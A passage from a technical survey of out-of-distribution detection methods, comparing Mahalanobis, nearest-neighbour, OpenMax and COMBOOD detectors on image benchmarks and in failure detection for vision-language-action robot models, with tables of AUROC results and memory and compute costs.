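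With only 655 images, a figure like 64.4% has a standard error of about 2 points, so such small leads may not hold on other images. The high error rates are much clearer, because every combination of model and detector that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested accepted at least 51% of the unknown images. Their tests included models that compare pictures with written class names, and some of these models were also given names of things to reject.

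These recent comparisons don't settle whether OpenMax or the Mahalanobis detector is better. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier leave out OpenMax, as do Rozumnyi and colleagues, and Bisgin and colleagues leave out the Mahalanobis detector. According to *VOLTA* (2026), a 2019 test included both methods. The two did best on Places, a collection of scene photographs, while ODIN did best on ImageNet. That test predates Mahalanobis++ and most current networks, so it is weak evidence for which of the two a user should choose today.

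Lyu and colleagues list AUROCs on small images for MetaMax, a successor to OpenMax, and nine other methods, most of which change the network or need extra training data. On TinyImageNet, MetaMax scores 0.846 and G-OpenMax 0.580, but OpenGAN reaches 0.907 and also beats MetaMax on the other three datasets. OpenGAN trains a separate network to recognise unknown inputs, so part of its lead comes from MetaMax leaving the classifier unchanged.

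### Combining distances

Nearest neighbours and the Mahalanobis distance can complement each other. *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) sums a score from each. The nearest-neighbour score uses final feature vectors scaled to length one. The Mahalanobis score uses only the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer, two numbers per layer, and measures their distance from a single centre for all the training data. These extremes restore some of the information about magnitude that scaling removes.

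The AUROCs below compare COMBOOD with its nearest-neighbour rival and the standard Mahalanobis detector:

| Network and known classes | Unknown inputs | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | near | 0.554 | 0.802 | 0.788 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | far | 0.727 | 0.824 | 0.859 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | near | 0.683 | 0.808 | 0.814 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | far | 0.892 | 0.980 | 0.984 |

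COMBOOD easily beats the standard Mahalanobis detector, but its advantage over nearest neighbours is small on ImageNet and disappears for near unknowns on CIFAR-100. Its success depends on how well the extreme values separate known from unknown inputs. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the extreme values alone detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.988, and adding them to the nearest-neighbour score raised its AUROC from 0.842 to 0.977. On handwritten digits, the extreme values alone reached only 0.604, and adding them lowered the nearest-neighbour AUROC from 0.824 to 0.777.

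These results are hard to compare with those in other papers because the meaning of "near" has changed. Rajasekaran and colleagues count iNaturalist's wildlife photographs as near unknowns for ImageNet, but they are far unknowns in the current version of OpenOOD.

Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure how sharply the energy score curves as the feature vector changes. They found that this curvature tends to be greater for unknown inputs than for known ones. In the toy network, however, it is 0.47 for the cat and 0.01 for the meaningless picture, because curvature shrinks as softmax becomes more certain. Park and colleagues partly even out the lengths of the feature vectors before computing the score. They report an average AUROC 1.63% higher than that of earlier methods on standard image tests, with an FPR95 2.30%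 lower.

*MM++* (2026) combines several layers of the network, as the 2018 Mahalanobis detector did. It joins the layers' scaled features and computes one distance from them, instead of learning a weight for each layer's distance.

### Robots and text

In robotics, the Mahalanobis distance is an alternative to methods that check whether a robot's plans make sense. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) tested it on two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models have no classes, so the detector measures the distance to the average features of the training data. It does this separately for each planned movement and keeps the largest distance.

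They compared this distance with three methods that need 32 samples at every step, and with a simple check of whether the robot's new plan agrees with its previous one. The measure below is the area under the precision-recall curve. It rewards a detector for catching failures without raising false alarms, and a perfect detector gets 1. The figures are averages over simulated tasks:

| Detector | X-VLA | π0.5 |
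|---|---|---|
| Entropy of 32 sampled plans | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Diffusion loss, 32 samples | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Disagreement between successive sets of sampled plans | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Agreement with the previous plan | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Mahalanobis distance and agreement combined | 0.94 | 0.72 |

The Mahalanobis distance ranked in the middle on both models. The method that ranked first on X-VLA came last on π0.5, so results from one robot model don't reliably predict results on another, as with image networks. Seligmann and colleagues recommend combining the distance with the agreement check because they catch different failures. The distance tends to raise the alarm earlier and is better at detecting a robot that repeats the same failed action, while the agreement check is better at detecting jerky, erratic movements.

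On six real tasks, the distance also performed about as well as two learned models of normal features. It averaged 0.91 on X-VLA and 0.72 on π0.5, while the first model averaged 0.92 and 0.73 and the second averaged 0.90 and 0.76.

Turning the distances into alarms was harder. Seligmann and colleagues set each threshold from 20 successful runs, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 5%. With so few runs, the conformal rule raises an alarm only when a score exceeds the scores of all 20, so one unusual run can set the threshold too high. On a task with blocks, the distance scored a respectable 0.73 on π0.5 but caught only 3% of failures at the chosen threshold. On a kitchen task, it scored 0.62 and caught 1%.

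Ho and colleagues report the opposite pattern for their gauge-reading robot. With the threshold at the 90th percentile of the calibration scores, the Mahalanobis distance flagged all 53 videos with unknown conditions, while next-frame prediction error flagged 48. They still prefer the prediction error because they think the Mahalanobis detector overfitted to the calibration videos. The detector's reported recognition rates, 90% for successes and 90% for known failures, also need checking, because no whole number of videos out of 45 or 37 gives exactly 90%.

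For language models, Ren and colleagues' chatbot results show how much the choice between the plain and relative distances can matter, but they don't show whether either would beat a nearest-neighbour score on the same features.

### Memory and computing time

The logit scores need almost no extra computation, while methods that keep every training example can need as much as the network itself. The table gives rough figures for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, 2,048 features and 1.3 million training images. It assumes four bytes per number and a direct search through all stored examples.

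| Method | Extra memory | Extra multiplications per input |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability, maximum logit, energy | none | almost none |
| OpenMax on logits, α = 10 | 4 MB | tens of thousands |
| Mahalanobis, shared covariance | 25 MB | 6 million |
| Nearest neighbours | 11 GB | 2.7 billion |
| EVM, all examples kept | 11 GB | 2.7 billion |

The network needs about 4 billion multiplications to process one picture, and computing the Mahalanobis distance adds less than 0.2% to that. Most of the memory the method uses holds the covariance matrix, which grows with the square of the number of features. Keeping a separate matrix for each of the 1,000 classes would take about 17 GB. Nearest-neighbour search needs much less computation if the user keeps only a sample of the training examples or uses an approximate search.

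The EVM also takes a lot of computation to prepare, because it compares each training picture with the pictures of all other classes. For all of ImageNet, that means about 850 billion pairs. It can discard redundant examples, but Bisgin and colleagues left this option off to get the best possible performance.

In tests on robots, the Mahalanobis distance also added little computation. Together with the agreement check, it lengthened each planning step by 2.2% on X-VLA and 1.3% on π0.5, and raised memory use by less than half a percent. Preparation took 70 minutes, nearly all of it spent running the training data through the model, compared with 153 and 183 minutes for the two learned alternatives. The methods that draw 32 samples were too slow to run in real time.

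Rajasekaran and colleagues call the matrix multiplications in the 2018 Mahalanobis detector "prohibitively expensive". That detector uses features from many layers, and its input perturbation requires extra passes through the network, which the current version avoids. Their own method, COMBOOD, takes an average of 5.4 milliseconds per image with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. This figure assumes that its two parts run at the same time, and running them one after the other would take longer.
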